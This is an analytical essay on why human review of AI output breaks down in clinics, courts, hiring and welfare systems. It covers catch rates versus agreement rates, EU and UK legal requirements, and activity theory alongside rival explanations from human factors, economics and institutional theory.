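# Why human review of AI output breaks down in everyday work: activity theory and the evidence from clinics, courts and content moderation

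## What reviewing AI output at work involves, and what counts as failure

In human review of AI output, a person, called the reviewer, must accept, change or reject what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Hospitals use it to check software readings of medical scans, courts to check statistical scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and social media companies to check posts that an automatic filter has marked as harmful. Organisations adopt it because AI systems make mistakes, and a person can weigh circumstances that the data leave out and answer for the decision afterwards. It is a form of human oversight, the broader term for a person deliberately checking an AI system's output with the power to change or stop it.

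In a typical case from radiology, a patient has had a CT scan of the head, and someone has to establish quickly whether there is fresh bleeding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability of haemorrhage. The output arrives on the radiologist's screen, usually in a queue with others. She reads the scan itself and the patient's notes as well as the highlighted patch, and compares her reading with the tool's. If the tool has marked a harmless calcium deposit as blood, or has marked nothing where she sees a bleed, she has to notice the mismatch and work out which reading is wrong. She then accepts or overrides the output, and records her decision by signing the report or correcting it. She is accountable for the result. A missed bleed can kill the patient, and a false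 alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Rubber-stamping, workarounds and non-use

Rubber-stamping means approving an output without doing the examination that the approval is supposed to certify. The radiologist does this when she signs off on the tool's "no bleeding" result after a glance at the summary screen. The doctor who reads her report then wrongly believes that a specialist has studied the scan.

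A workaround is an informal way of getting work done that skips a required step or completes it only in name. Suppose a radiologist has twenty scans waiting, and the software requires a typed justification for every override. She clicks "accept" on a false alarm and writes the correct finding in the free-text part of the report. She has examined the scan carefully, and the patient gets the right treatment. But the log wrongly shows that she agreed with the alarm, and the people who maintain the tool do not learn of its mistake.

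Non-use means leaving an AI output unread, or giving it no weight, when the procedure formally includes it. After too many false alarms, a radiologist may read every scan without opening the tool's panel. The tool's errors then do no harm, but she also misses its correct warnings, so a bleed that it detected and she overlooked goes untreated.

Rubber-stamping, non-use and workarounds can overlap. For example, a reviewer who approves a whole queue with one click is using a workaround to rubber-stamp. The failures still cause different harm, because rubber-stamping leaves the decision to the AI system, while non-use leaves it to the unaided human. A workaround can do either while the record shows a proper joint decision. Telling staff to trust the tool less might reduce rubber-stamping but would probably make non-use worse.

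A reviewer can also rubber-stamp some decisions while properly reviewing others. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concerns a hiring manager who sees each candidate's answers together with a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamped, even though she properly reviewed the green candidates. Most of the employers in the inquiry thought their managers' involvement was meaningful, but the ICO's evidence indicated that, in practice, they were using the tools to make decisions automatically.

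### Agreement rate and catch rate

The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects, is more informative about whether people are really reviewing than the agreement rate, the share of all outputs they accept. Organisations often start with the agreement rate because it is easy to get from a log. But a rate near 100% does not necessarily mean that review is failing, since a careful reviewer of a good AI system will accept most of its outputs.

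Take 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong, and two imaginary reviewers.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs stopped (of 40) | 36 | 4 |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected (of 960) | 10 | 10 |
| Outputs approved (of 1,000) | 954 | 986 |
| Agreement rate | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Errors that pass | 4 | 36 |

The two agreement rates differ by 3.2 percentage points, but the second reviewer misses nine times as many errors. The agreement rate is $1 - pc - (1-p)f$, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. When *p* is 4%, going from catching no errors to catching all of them lowers the agreement rate by only four points, and a slight change in *f* can cancel out that drop. A reviewer who rejected 46 outputs at random would have the same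 95.4% agreement rate as the careful reviewer but would catch only about two of the 40 errors.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess risk in domestic violence cases. According to an external audit, officers accepted what it recommended 95% of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, cites the audit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and comments that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about independent judgment. How serious those doubts should be depends on how often the system is wrong, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it 95% of the time. If it were wrong in 20% of cases, officers must have followed a wrong recommendation in at least 15% of all cases.

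Catch rates are harder to measure, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. In radiology a later scan may show this, but in recruitment hardly anyone finds out how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Organisations can plant errors to test reviewers. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threat items into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners which ones they missed. Organisations can also re-examine a sample of the cases in which reviewer and system agreed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends checking the reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend, and warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either. Some corrections are themselves mistakes, like the ten good outputs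 that each imaginary reviewer rejected.

Reviewers can have a low catch rate without rubber-stamping. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised AI agents that wrote code. They examined the work by running tests and inspecting the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. An observer who counted their actions or asked how sure they felt would have rated the review too highly.

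### What the law requires

The main European rule on human review of AI output is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. It places its demands on the system's provider and reaches the reviewer only indirectly. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.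 *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which would include many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

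Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Human review takes a decision out of the ban, so it matters whether the review is genuine. When the UK still applied the EU's text, its data protection regulator, the ICO, warned that a decision may legally remain "solely automated" if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its outputs (summarised in the Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22, but a first compromise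 draft among the member states dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi.

The UK now has its own version, Article 22A, which makes "meaningful human involvement" the explicit test. Under draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must look at the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. These conditions apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

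### Common assumptions, and a working definition

Rules of this kind work only if a reviewer with the right powers and information will use them. The EDPS doubts that organisations can take this for granted, and its paper argues against each of the assumptions they commonly make. Some are about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers foresaw, or will hand control to a person when it can't handle a situation. Others are about how people and systems work together: that a recommendation leaves human judgment untouched, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, that explanations improve oversight, and that a reviewer can make up for a defective system. The remaining assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to do it.

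Poland's job centres are the paper's example of an override that existed mainly in the rules. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had declared. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

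The EDPS chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often each assumption fails, and the paper deliberately includes automated systems that don't use AI. The cases still suggest that the power to override is not enough, since both the Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff had that power on paper.

The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. In a fuller working definition by Gaube and about eighteen co-authors from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, human oversight is a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law indicate that they should. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so signing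 every report is not enough by itself.

The framework distinguishes three levels of ambition. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the reviewer has to identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which, at its fullest, the human and the system together do better than either would alone. The 1,000 outputs show how much these levels can differ in practice. With no reviewer, 40 decisions would be wrong. The careful reviewer reduces the total to 14, with four missed errors and ten wrongly rejected outputs. The inattentive reviewer misses 36 errors and adds ten, for a total of 46. If every mistake is equally serious, the organisation would have done better without the inattentive reviewer.

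Gaube and colleagues also list what a reviewer needs to succeed. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer then needs authority, skill and willingness, as well as an option that is feasible in the time available and has acceptable downsides. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on which the EDPS draws, lists four requirements: the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The job itself can undermine self-control. In the paper's example, a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles loses it because the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

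Lists like these name the conditions without settling which usually fails first, or why. The Polish case allows at least three readings. Perhaps the advisers trusted the algorithm too readily, in which case better training or a warning might have helped. Perhaps they understood its faults but kept quiet because overriding it could get them into trouble, while approving its output could not. Or perhaps the centres had organised the work so that nobody with that caseload and those managers could have reviewed the categories properly, however attentive or brave. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein leans towards the organisational explanation, arguing that organisations use oversight as a managerial instrument to balance legal compliance, efficiency and the distribution of blame. Activity theory, which studies work through its tools, rules and division of labour,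 also starts with how the work is organised. The choice of explanation matters in practice because each calls for a different remedy.

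## How activity theory describes work, and what it predicts about review

Activity theory began in Soviet psychology between the world wars, as an alternative to explaining behaviour as a response to stimuli. Its founder, Lev Vygotsky, argued that people act on the world through tools and signs handed down by their culture. Engeström (1999), in *Introduction to the German edition of Learning by Expanding*, describes this idea, mediation, as the core of the theory's first generation. For example, a radiologist looking for a bleed interprets the grey patches on a scan through the scanner's settings, the categories of her specialty and, more recently, the outline that an AI tool draws around a suspect region. If Vygotsky was right, the outline becomes part of how she looks at the scan, so she can't simply check it against a judgment it hasn't influenced.

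Vygotsky's unit of analysis was still one person with a tool. His pupil Aleksei Leont'ev widened it with the example of a prehistoric hunt, first published in 1947. A beater is hungry, yet he frightens the animals away. This makes sense only because other hunters are waiting in ambush and will give him a share of the meat. Leont'ev called the whole hunt the activity, and the beater's part in it an action. Engeström (1987), in *Learning by Expanding*, concludes that only actions are individual. He adds that where labour is divided, people mostly take part without being fully aware of what the whole activity is for.

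In that book, Yrjö Engeström, a Finnish researcher, drew a model of a whole workplace, which Leont'ev had never done. The model is a triangle connecting six elements, and Engeström and his colleagues have since applied it to workplaces from cleaning companies to courts. The definitions in the table come from Sannino and Engeström (2018), in *Cultural-historical activity theory*. The right-hand column applies them to a radiologist checking an AI tool's finding on a head CT scan.

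| Element | Definition | The radiologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or group whose point of view the analyst adopts | The radiologist who must accept or override the finding |
| Object | The raw material or problem that the work aims to transform | This patient's possible bleed and, more generally, illness in the people the hospital serves |
| Instruments | Tools and signs | The images, the tool's highlight and probability, the patient's notes, the diagnostic categories |
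| Community | Everyone who shares the same general object | Emergency doctors, radiographers, nurses, other radiologists, the department's managers |
| Rules | Explicit and implicit regulations, norms, conventions and standards | Sign every report, justify every override in writing, and (unwritten) keep the queue short |
| Division of labour | Who does which tasks, and who has power and status over whom | The tool reads first and she reads second; the head of department sets her workload; the supplier sets the alarm threshold |

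The object is the hardest of the six elements to define. It is broader and longer-lasting than a goal, which belongs to a single short action. Sannino and Engeström note that medical practitioners may all agree that they work on health and illness, but describe that object differently depending on their personal history and position in the division of labour. In a radiology department, the radiologist may be working on a patient, her manager on a queue and the compliance officer on a set of records that will pass an audit. A quick approval helps to clear the queue but serves the patient badly.

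The model also changes where an investigator looks for the cause of a failure. In 1941 the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett discussed Royal Air Force pilots who had to control height, course and speed together on a flight simulator. Long practice at one part of the task did not make them worse at it, but their performance dropped when they had to do everything at once. Many didn't notice, and blamed the experimenter or the equipment. Bartlett's explanation was that the pilots' central control had come to tolerate larger errors without their knowledge. In *Learning by Expanding*, Engeström objects to looking for the explanation inside the pilot's head, since flying depends on ground control and an elaborate division of labour. However, he only suggests this alternative and offers no data on the pilots to show that it explains their errors better.

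### How checking becomes automatic

In *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* (1978), Leont'ev distinguished three levels in what people do. An activity has a motive, which Leont'ev equates with its object. An action has a conscious goal. An operation is a method of carrying out an action under particular conditions. If the conditions change but the goal doesn't, only the operations change. For the radiologist, caring for patients is the activity, and finding out whether the tool is right about this scan is an action. Scrolling through the slices, adjusting the contrast and moving the pointer to "accept" are operations.

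Actions can turn into operations. A learner driver shifts gear as an action, with all her attention on getting the lever into place. Later her goal is to change speed, and shifting gear is one of the ways she does it. Leont'ev writes that for an experienced driver in normal traffic, it is as if the gear shift did not exist. In his explanation, the shift becomes an operation partly through repetition, but also because it is now a step in a larger action, whose goal is the only one she is aware of.

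The same thing can happen to a reviewer. In her first weeks with the tool, the radiologist compares its reading with her own to find out whether it is right, and also as a step towards finishing the report. Over hundreds of scans in which the tool is right, or nobody tells her that it was wrong, the comparison gradually loses its separate goal. Her goal is now to clear the list, and glancing at the highlighted patch has become a routine part of that, as shifting gear is of driving. She never decided to stop checking, and if an auditor asked, she might sincerely say that she checks every scan.

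Leont'ev also thought that the process could reverse. *A Propos of the Historical Development of Consciousness* uses the example of a trained marksman, who no longer tells himself to hold his breath or press the butt to his shoulder. He becomes conscious of lining up the sights only when something about it departs from normal. Similarly, a reader is unaware of the print until she meets a crude misprint. Koschmann, Kuutti and Hickman (1996), in *An Explication of the Concept of Breakdown in Heidegger, Leontjev, Dewey*, describe this as operations "unfolding" back into an action when the conditions they need are missing.

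This is more reassuring for marksmanship than for human review, because an AI error may not disturb the reviewer's routine at all. A false "no bleeding" result appears in the same typeface and place as a true one, and the reviewer accepts both with the same button. The routine breaks down if the software freezes, the output is absurd, or a ward calls about a bleed she missed, but a plausible error does not interrupt it. On this account, the fictional threats that airports insert into X-ray screening are artificial breakdowns that force screeners to look consciously again.

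Automatic operations can be useful. An experienced radiologist presumably reads much of a scan without spelling out each step, and reads better for it. The important difference between operations is which conditions they respond to. Her trained reading responds to the scan, so an odd shadow can interrupt it, but a habit of clicking "accept" responds to the screen and will be interrupted only if the screen looks odd.

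Leont'ev distinguished two kinds of operation. People form some operations by first doing each step deliberately, and these stay flexible and open to conscious control. Other operations arise as people adapt to conditions, and were never under deliberate control. A radiologist who learned to read scans before the tool arrived has a conscious procedure to fall back on. A new recruit who has only worked through a queue of AI outputs, and has become faster at it, may have no such procedure, but she would look as competent as her older colleague until the tool failed.

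A habit can also become self-defeating in a setting that looks the same but has a different structure, a point *Learning by Expanding* takes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. If the supplier of an AI tool replaces the model, for example, the screen may look exactly as before while the errors fall on different patients. A radiologist who had learned to be suspicious of calcium deposits would then be checking the wrong cases.

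Motive also affects how people read. In Leont'ev's example, a student who reads a set text to prepare for a profession takes it in differently from one who reads it to pass an exam. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a case to treat the patient may notice different things from one who reads it to fill in the log, even if both spend the same time on it.

### Four levels of contradiction

Leont'ev's levels explain how checking could become automatic, but not why an organisation would arrange work so that this happens. Activity theory explains that through contradictions, lasting structural conflicts within or between activity systems. *Learning by Expanding* distinguishes four levels of contradiction and illustrates each with the work of a general practitioner.

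The primary contradiction is between use value and exchange value. In Marx's terms, a thing has use value because it is good for something, and exchange value because its owner can trade it. Engeström finds both in every element of work under capitalism. Medicines help patients, but companies also advertise and sell them for profit, and a doctor faces both facts whenever she prescribes. Review of AI output has both kinds of value too. It is useful if it stops errors. It is also labour that an employer pays for by the hour, and it produces a signature that lets a hospital bill for the report or a supplier advertise that a human checks every decision, purposes that a hasty signature serves as well as a careful one.

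Secondary contradictions lie between two elements. In one of Engeström's examples, a doctor's instruments, the traditional disease categories, fit badly with an object that increasingly consists of ambiguous complaints with social and psychological sides. In the other, a stiff hierarchy prevents people from using what an advanced tool makes possible. In human review, an AI tool can deliver findings faster than anyone can examine them, while the rules require someone to examine each one. In the Polish job centres, the rules gave advisers the authority to change the algorithm's category, but the division of labour, with its heavy caseloads and nervous managers, took most of it away.

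A tertiary contradiction arises when someone introduces the object of a more advanced form of the activity into the existing one. Engeström says that "advanced" here does not simply mean better. He imagines administrators who order doctors to adopt the procedures of a more holistic medicine. The doctors may implement them formally, he writes, but the old form of the work will probably resist them and keep them subordinate. His example is from 1987 and concerns general practice, but it fits review fairly closely. If a hospital adds a careful review step to a department that it still runs for speed, the staff might fill in the new form and go on working as before.

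Quaternary contradictions are between the central activity and the neighbouring activities that make its tools, train its people, write its rules or use its results. For example, a doctor tells a patient to change how he lives, and the patient resists because he has to fit the advice around other demands. In radiology, the supplier of an AI tool might set it to miss as few bleeds as possible, since a missed bleed would damage the supplier's reputation. Each extra false alarm then takes up several minutes of the radiologist's time but has almost no effect on the supplier. Later work made this level more central, with Sannino and Engeström treating two activity systems that partly share an object as the smallest unit worth analysing.

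### Telling a contradiction from a bad day

Engeström and his colleague Annalisa Sannino hold that people cannot see contradictions directly and can identify them only through their manifestations. *Contradictions and Technology in Higher Education* quotes this view and surveys the terms researchers use for the manifestations, from "breakdowns" to "misfits". Activity theory uses the term "disturbances" for visible departures from the expected course of work. *From Contradictions to Expansive Transformations in Technology-Mediated Higher Education*, citing Cole and Engeström, says that disturbances are the norm in activity systems and equilibrium is the exception.

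Researchers therefore have to infer contradictions from what people do and say. For *Discursive manifestations of contradictions in organizational change efforts* (2011), Engeström and Sannino examined transcripts of eight workshop sessions, totalling 189,398 words, and identified four kinds of manifestation: dilemmas, conflicts, critical conflicts and double binds. *Learning through obstacles in an interprofessional team meeting* extends the method to a team that cares for people with both an intellectual disability and a psychiatric disorder. The team first presented an obstacle in its work as a conflict. During the discussion, the obstacle became a critical conflict and finally a dilemma between two rules, one of them professional confidentiality.

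Not every disturbance comes from a contradiction. A radiologist may miss a bleed because she slept badly or because her monitor is faulty. A contradiction is a more plausible cause if the failure recurs with different people and someone can name the two demands that conflict. Even then, the analyst may argue in a circle, inferring the contradiction from the failures and then using it to explain them. One way to avoid this is to identify the two demands from staffing plans, targets and written procedures before counting the failures.

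### A reviewer with 160 cases

Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to read a case independently and must clear 160 cases in an eight-hour day. The quota allows only three minutes a case, and reading them all independently would take 16 hours. The written requirements therefore conflict before anyone makes a mistake.

She can copy the AI, read a sample and approve the rest, skim everything, or read properly and miss the quota. To compare these options, assume as before that 4% of the outputs are wrong and a full reading catches 90% of the errors. Also assume that approving a case unread takes half a minute. In a five-day week she receives 800 cases, so 32 of the outputs are wrong.

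| What she does | Cases signed | Cases read in full | Wrong outputs approved | What her manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 800 | 0 | 32 | Quota met, 100% agreement |
| Reads a sample, approves the rest | 800 | 360 | About 19 | Quota met, about 98% agreement |
| Skims every case for three minutes | 800 | 0 | Depends on what half a reading reveals | Quota met |
| Reads every case she signs | 400 | 400 | About 2 | Half the quota, 400 cases waiting |

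An organisation that records only output and agreement will reward the first three and penalise the fourth. Copying looks best, because it takes 80 minutes a day and produces no disagreements to resolve. The British regulator's draft guidance asks for meaningful involvement in every decision, so the cases a sampler doesn't read fall short of it, just as copied cases do. Timing each case would expose the copier, unless she leaves cases open on her screen while she does something else. A sampler and a skimmer both average about three minutes a case, so a manager would have to look at the individual times to tell them apart.

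She could also make up the difference in her own time. Sannino and Engeström recall a 1980s study of cleaners who worked to measured schedules at a large company. On video, many of them dragged the vacuum cleaner to the far end of the room and worked clumsily backwards to the door. Several said they had learned to clean this way at home, and one said it avoided leaving footprints on the floor. They were dissatisfied with the standard the schedule allowed and did more than they were instructed to do, often under great stress and time pressure. The researchers called this "the cleaner's bad conscience". A radiologist who trained in a department where a signature meant a full reading may bring a similar standard to the queue and stay late for the scans that worry her. She can't add eight hours to every day, but the extra time she does work can hide part of the shortfall from her manager.

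An economist who knew the quota would also expect the reviewer to cut corners. Activity theory adds a list of the parts of the work that could be changed to resolve the conflict. Adding a second reviewer would change the division of labour and bring the load to 80 cases each, which is exactly eight hours' reading. Lowering the quota would change the rules, and a tool that halved the reading time without hiding errors would change the instruments. A more conscientious replacement for the reviewer would still face 16 hours of reading, because none of these would have changed.

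### Double bind and expansive learning

In 1956 Bateson and his colleagues used the term "double bind" for a situation in which someone in an intense relationship receives two commands that contradict each other and cannot comment on the conflict. In Bateson's example, a master holds up a stick and will strike the pupil for calling it real, for calling it unreal, or for saying nothing. The reviewer with 160 cases is in a double bind if her employer will blame her both for errors in the cases she signs and for the cases she leaves unreviewed, and if saying that she doesn't have enough time would mark her as slow. If her manager would listen and cut the quota, she still faces a contradiction, but not a double bind in Bateson's sense.

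*Learning by Expanding* defines a double bind in more social terms, as a dilemma that people cannot resolve through separate individual actions, but in which they can create a new form of activity by acting together. By this definition the reviewer is in a double bind even if she is free to complain. Every option in the table is an individual action, and whichever she chooses, the next day's 160 cases will still take 16 hours to read.

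Bateson's pupil can also reach up and take the stick away. Engeström calls the collective version of this expansive learning: people question the accepted practice, work out what is wrong with it, and build a new one with a wider object. His example is a campaign for nuclear disarmament that seven American children, aged 12 to 17, started in 1981. None of them could do much alone about the arms race. They invited other children to write to President Reagan, received more than 8,000 letters within about a year, and read them aloud in front of the White House. By then the campaign had begun to turn into a network of local groups. Reviewers might begin in a similar way, by admitting to one another that they read fewer than half of their cases and taking the figures to the department together. They might then change what the signature certifies, which cases need a full reading, or who sets the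 number of cases.

Engeström adopts the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov's idea that every new way of working first appears as a deviation from the accepted norm, which means a workaround may point to a better way of working. When the radiologist accepts a false alarm and types the right finding in the free-text box, she makes the log inaccurate, but she also shows that the override form takes longer than her work allows and roughly what a usable one would look like. To draw on such knowledge, Engeström's group had staff analyse recordings of disturbances in their own work, and developed this into a workshop method called the Change Laboratory.

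Engeström writes that a full cycle of expansive learning is uncommon and typically requires long-term effort and deliberate interventions. In the 1987 book, he criticises two Soviet psychologists for assuming that people who have lost their direction will find a new one sooner or later. He argues that this loss of direction often lasts and leads to passivity and withdrawal, or to a return to an older form of the activity. A radiologist who has closed the tool's panel for good and gone back to reading scans as she did before would be an example of such a return.

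### Five predictions about human review

Engeström and Leont'ev's ideas lead to five predictions about human review, although neither was writing about AI. For each prediction, we can say what evidence would count against it.

1. Reviewers will use the same kind of tool differently where the object, the rules or the division of labour differ. Leont'ev held that a thing is a tool only within a system of activity, and becomes an abstraction outside it. An identical risk score could therefore settle the matter in one office and go unread in the next. The prediction would fail if agreement rates and catch rates depended mainly on the tool's accuracy and display, and hardly varied between workplaces. It is also the least demanding of the five, since most theories of organisations would allow for some variation. To count in favour of activity theory, the differences have to follow the elements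 that it names.

2. Checking will become automatic after a long run of uneventful cases, and conscious again after a breakdown. Catch rates should fall as correct outputs accumulate, recover when the reviewer discovers an error, and then begin to fall again. Evidence of this pattern would not favour activity theory over every rival. Koschmann and colleagues find very similar accounts of breakdown in the philosophers Martin Heidegger and John Dewey, and Dewey explained it through habits. A more distinctive test follows from Leont'ev's point about larger actions. Checking should become automatic sooner when it is a step on the way to finishing something else than when finding errors is the reviewer's whole task.

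3. Workarounds will cluster where two demands cannot both be met. In the example, they should be fairly rare while the quota is below 80 cases a day and common above it, whoever is doing the reviewing. Evidence against this would be workarounds that are spread evenly across tasks, or that follow particular people when they move to a job without the conflict.

4. Training or a new interface will do little on its own while the conflict remains. Engeström holds that no plan for the future of an activity will lead to expansive change unless it resolves the contradictions of the present one. A course that cut the reading time from six minutes to five would still leave more than 13 hours' work in an eight-hour day. But an interface that really did allow a full reading in three minutes would remove the conflict, and activity theory would expect that to work. Researchers need to say beforehand which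 kind of change they are testing. Otherwise they can explain any success by saying that it must have resolved the contradiction, and any failure by saying that it did not.

5. Responsibility will stay with the reviewer after authority has moved elsewhere. This depends on two points in the theory. Division of labour includes power as well as tasks, and older forms of an activity survive in its rules long after the work has changed. The rule that the person who signs must answer for the decision comes from a time when that person made it. A supplier may since have taken over the alarm threshold, and a manager the number of minutes per case, without anyone rewriting the rule. The derivation is looser than the other four, because the theory doesn't specify how long an old rule can survive or who might benefit from keeping it. The prediction would be wrong if organisations that moved control over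 thresholds and workload away from reviewers usually moved the formal accountability as well.

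## Competing explanations, and criticisms of activity theory

Attention research, economics and the sociology of organisations all predict, as activity theory does, that reviewers will approve too much. They give different reasons, and some need fewer assumptions. Activity theory's extra assumptions are justified only if it explains failures or identifies remedies that the other explanations can't.

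### Attention and skill

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, worried about reviewers long before machine learning reached most workplaces. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators who monitor automated industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can, partly because they consider people unreliable. The operator must then do whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, and notice when the automation goes wrong.

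Bainbridge argues that people are badly placed to watch an automated plant and take over when it behaves strangely. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who no longer run the plant also lose the skill of running it, yet they have to take over when it needs more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that context.

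Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an alert expert. An employer installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator can't retrace its work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A radiologist faces it when a tool that spots small bleeds better than she does marks one she can't see.

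Bainbridge also noticed early versions of rubber-stamping and non-use. A traditional way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system too little. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but the review explains both through attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People who have found a tool reliable direct their attention to where they think they need it more. Automation bias can produce two kinds of mistake: a radiologist may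 act on a false alarm, or she may overlook a bleed because the tool marked nothing.

Human factors research is a strong rival to activity theory because it covers the design of jobs as well as individual attention. Bainbridge wanted engineers to redesign the job, for example by letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and by making the computer use methods and work at a speed that a person can follow. She also discussed the pay and status of workers whose jobs had lost their skilled tasks. Activity theory starts with the reasons an organisation would create such a job. But if a reviewer has ample time and still misses errors after a long run of correct outputs, human factors research can explain the lapse without reference to quotas or managers.

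### When checking pays

An economist can explain the same behaviour without any lapse of attention. Suppose that a reviewer decides, case by case, whether to check. Checking is worthwhile only if

$$p \times c \times H > k$$

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *c* is the chance that a check will catch the error, *H* is the harm that catching it avoids, and *k* is the cost of the check. For the reviewer with 160 cases, *p* is 4%, *c* is 90% and a check takes six minutes. The left side is then 0.036*H*, so checking pays only if an average error does more harm than 167 minutes of her time is worth. A missed bleed easily passes that test, but a wrongly filed customer complaint may not.

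The condition does not count good outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects. The careful reviewer stopped 36 errors in 1,000 outputs but also rejected ten good ones. If a wrongful rejection does as much harm as an error, the gain per case falls to 0.026*H* and the threshold rises to about 231 minutes.

The reviewer also has less at stake than the patient. A missed bleed injures the patient, but the reviewer is penalized only if someone traces the error to her. If one missed error in ten is traced, checking is in her own interest only if the penalty is at least as bad for her as losing about 28 hours of her time. Overriding the AI can also count against her, as it could for the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

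Better AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the threshold of harm above which an error is worth checking for rises from 167 to 667 minutes. When the harm lies between those figures, a rational reviewer will check the worse system's outputs and accept the better system's without checking. Ignoring wrongful rejections, she would let four errors in 1,000 outputs pass from the worse system and ten from the better one. She would also save 100 hours of checking, so skipping the checks may be reasonable, but it is misleading if her employer has promised that a person examines every decision.

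On this account, the remedy is to make careful checking more worthwhile for reviewers. An employer can trace errors to them, reward them for catching mistakes, or make checks quicker. Activity theorists would object that no bonus enables a reviewer to do 16 hours of reading in an eight-hour day. An economist can reply that the explanation already accounts for the quota, because each check takes time from other waiting cases.

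People who do more than their incentives reward, like the cleaners with a "bad conscience", are harder to explain with the formula. An economist can count their pride as part of *H*, but without a separate measure of pride, the formula would fit whatever the cleaners did.

### Procedures that organisations keep for show

Both accounts so far assume that the organisation wants its reviewers to catch errors. But Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion regard them as proper, whether or not the procedures make the work more effective. One of their examples is the economic forecast that nobody in a company may read, understand or believe. It reassures investors, and if the company's plans fail, the managers can show that they acted prudently. A human signature under an AI decision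 could serve the same purpose.

Such procedures tend to get in the way of the work. Enforcing them strictly would slow an organisation down, but dropping them would make it look negligent. Organisations usually respond with what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, where the procedure stays in the rulebook and staff do what the situation requires. Managers delegate to professionals, assume that everyone acts in good faith, and avoid collecting data on results. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Accreditors and government agencies cooperate by taking credentials at face value.

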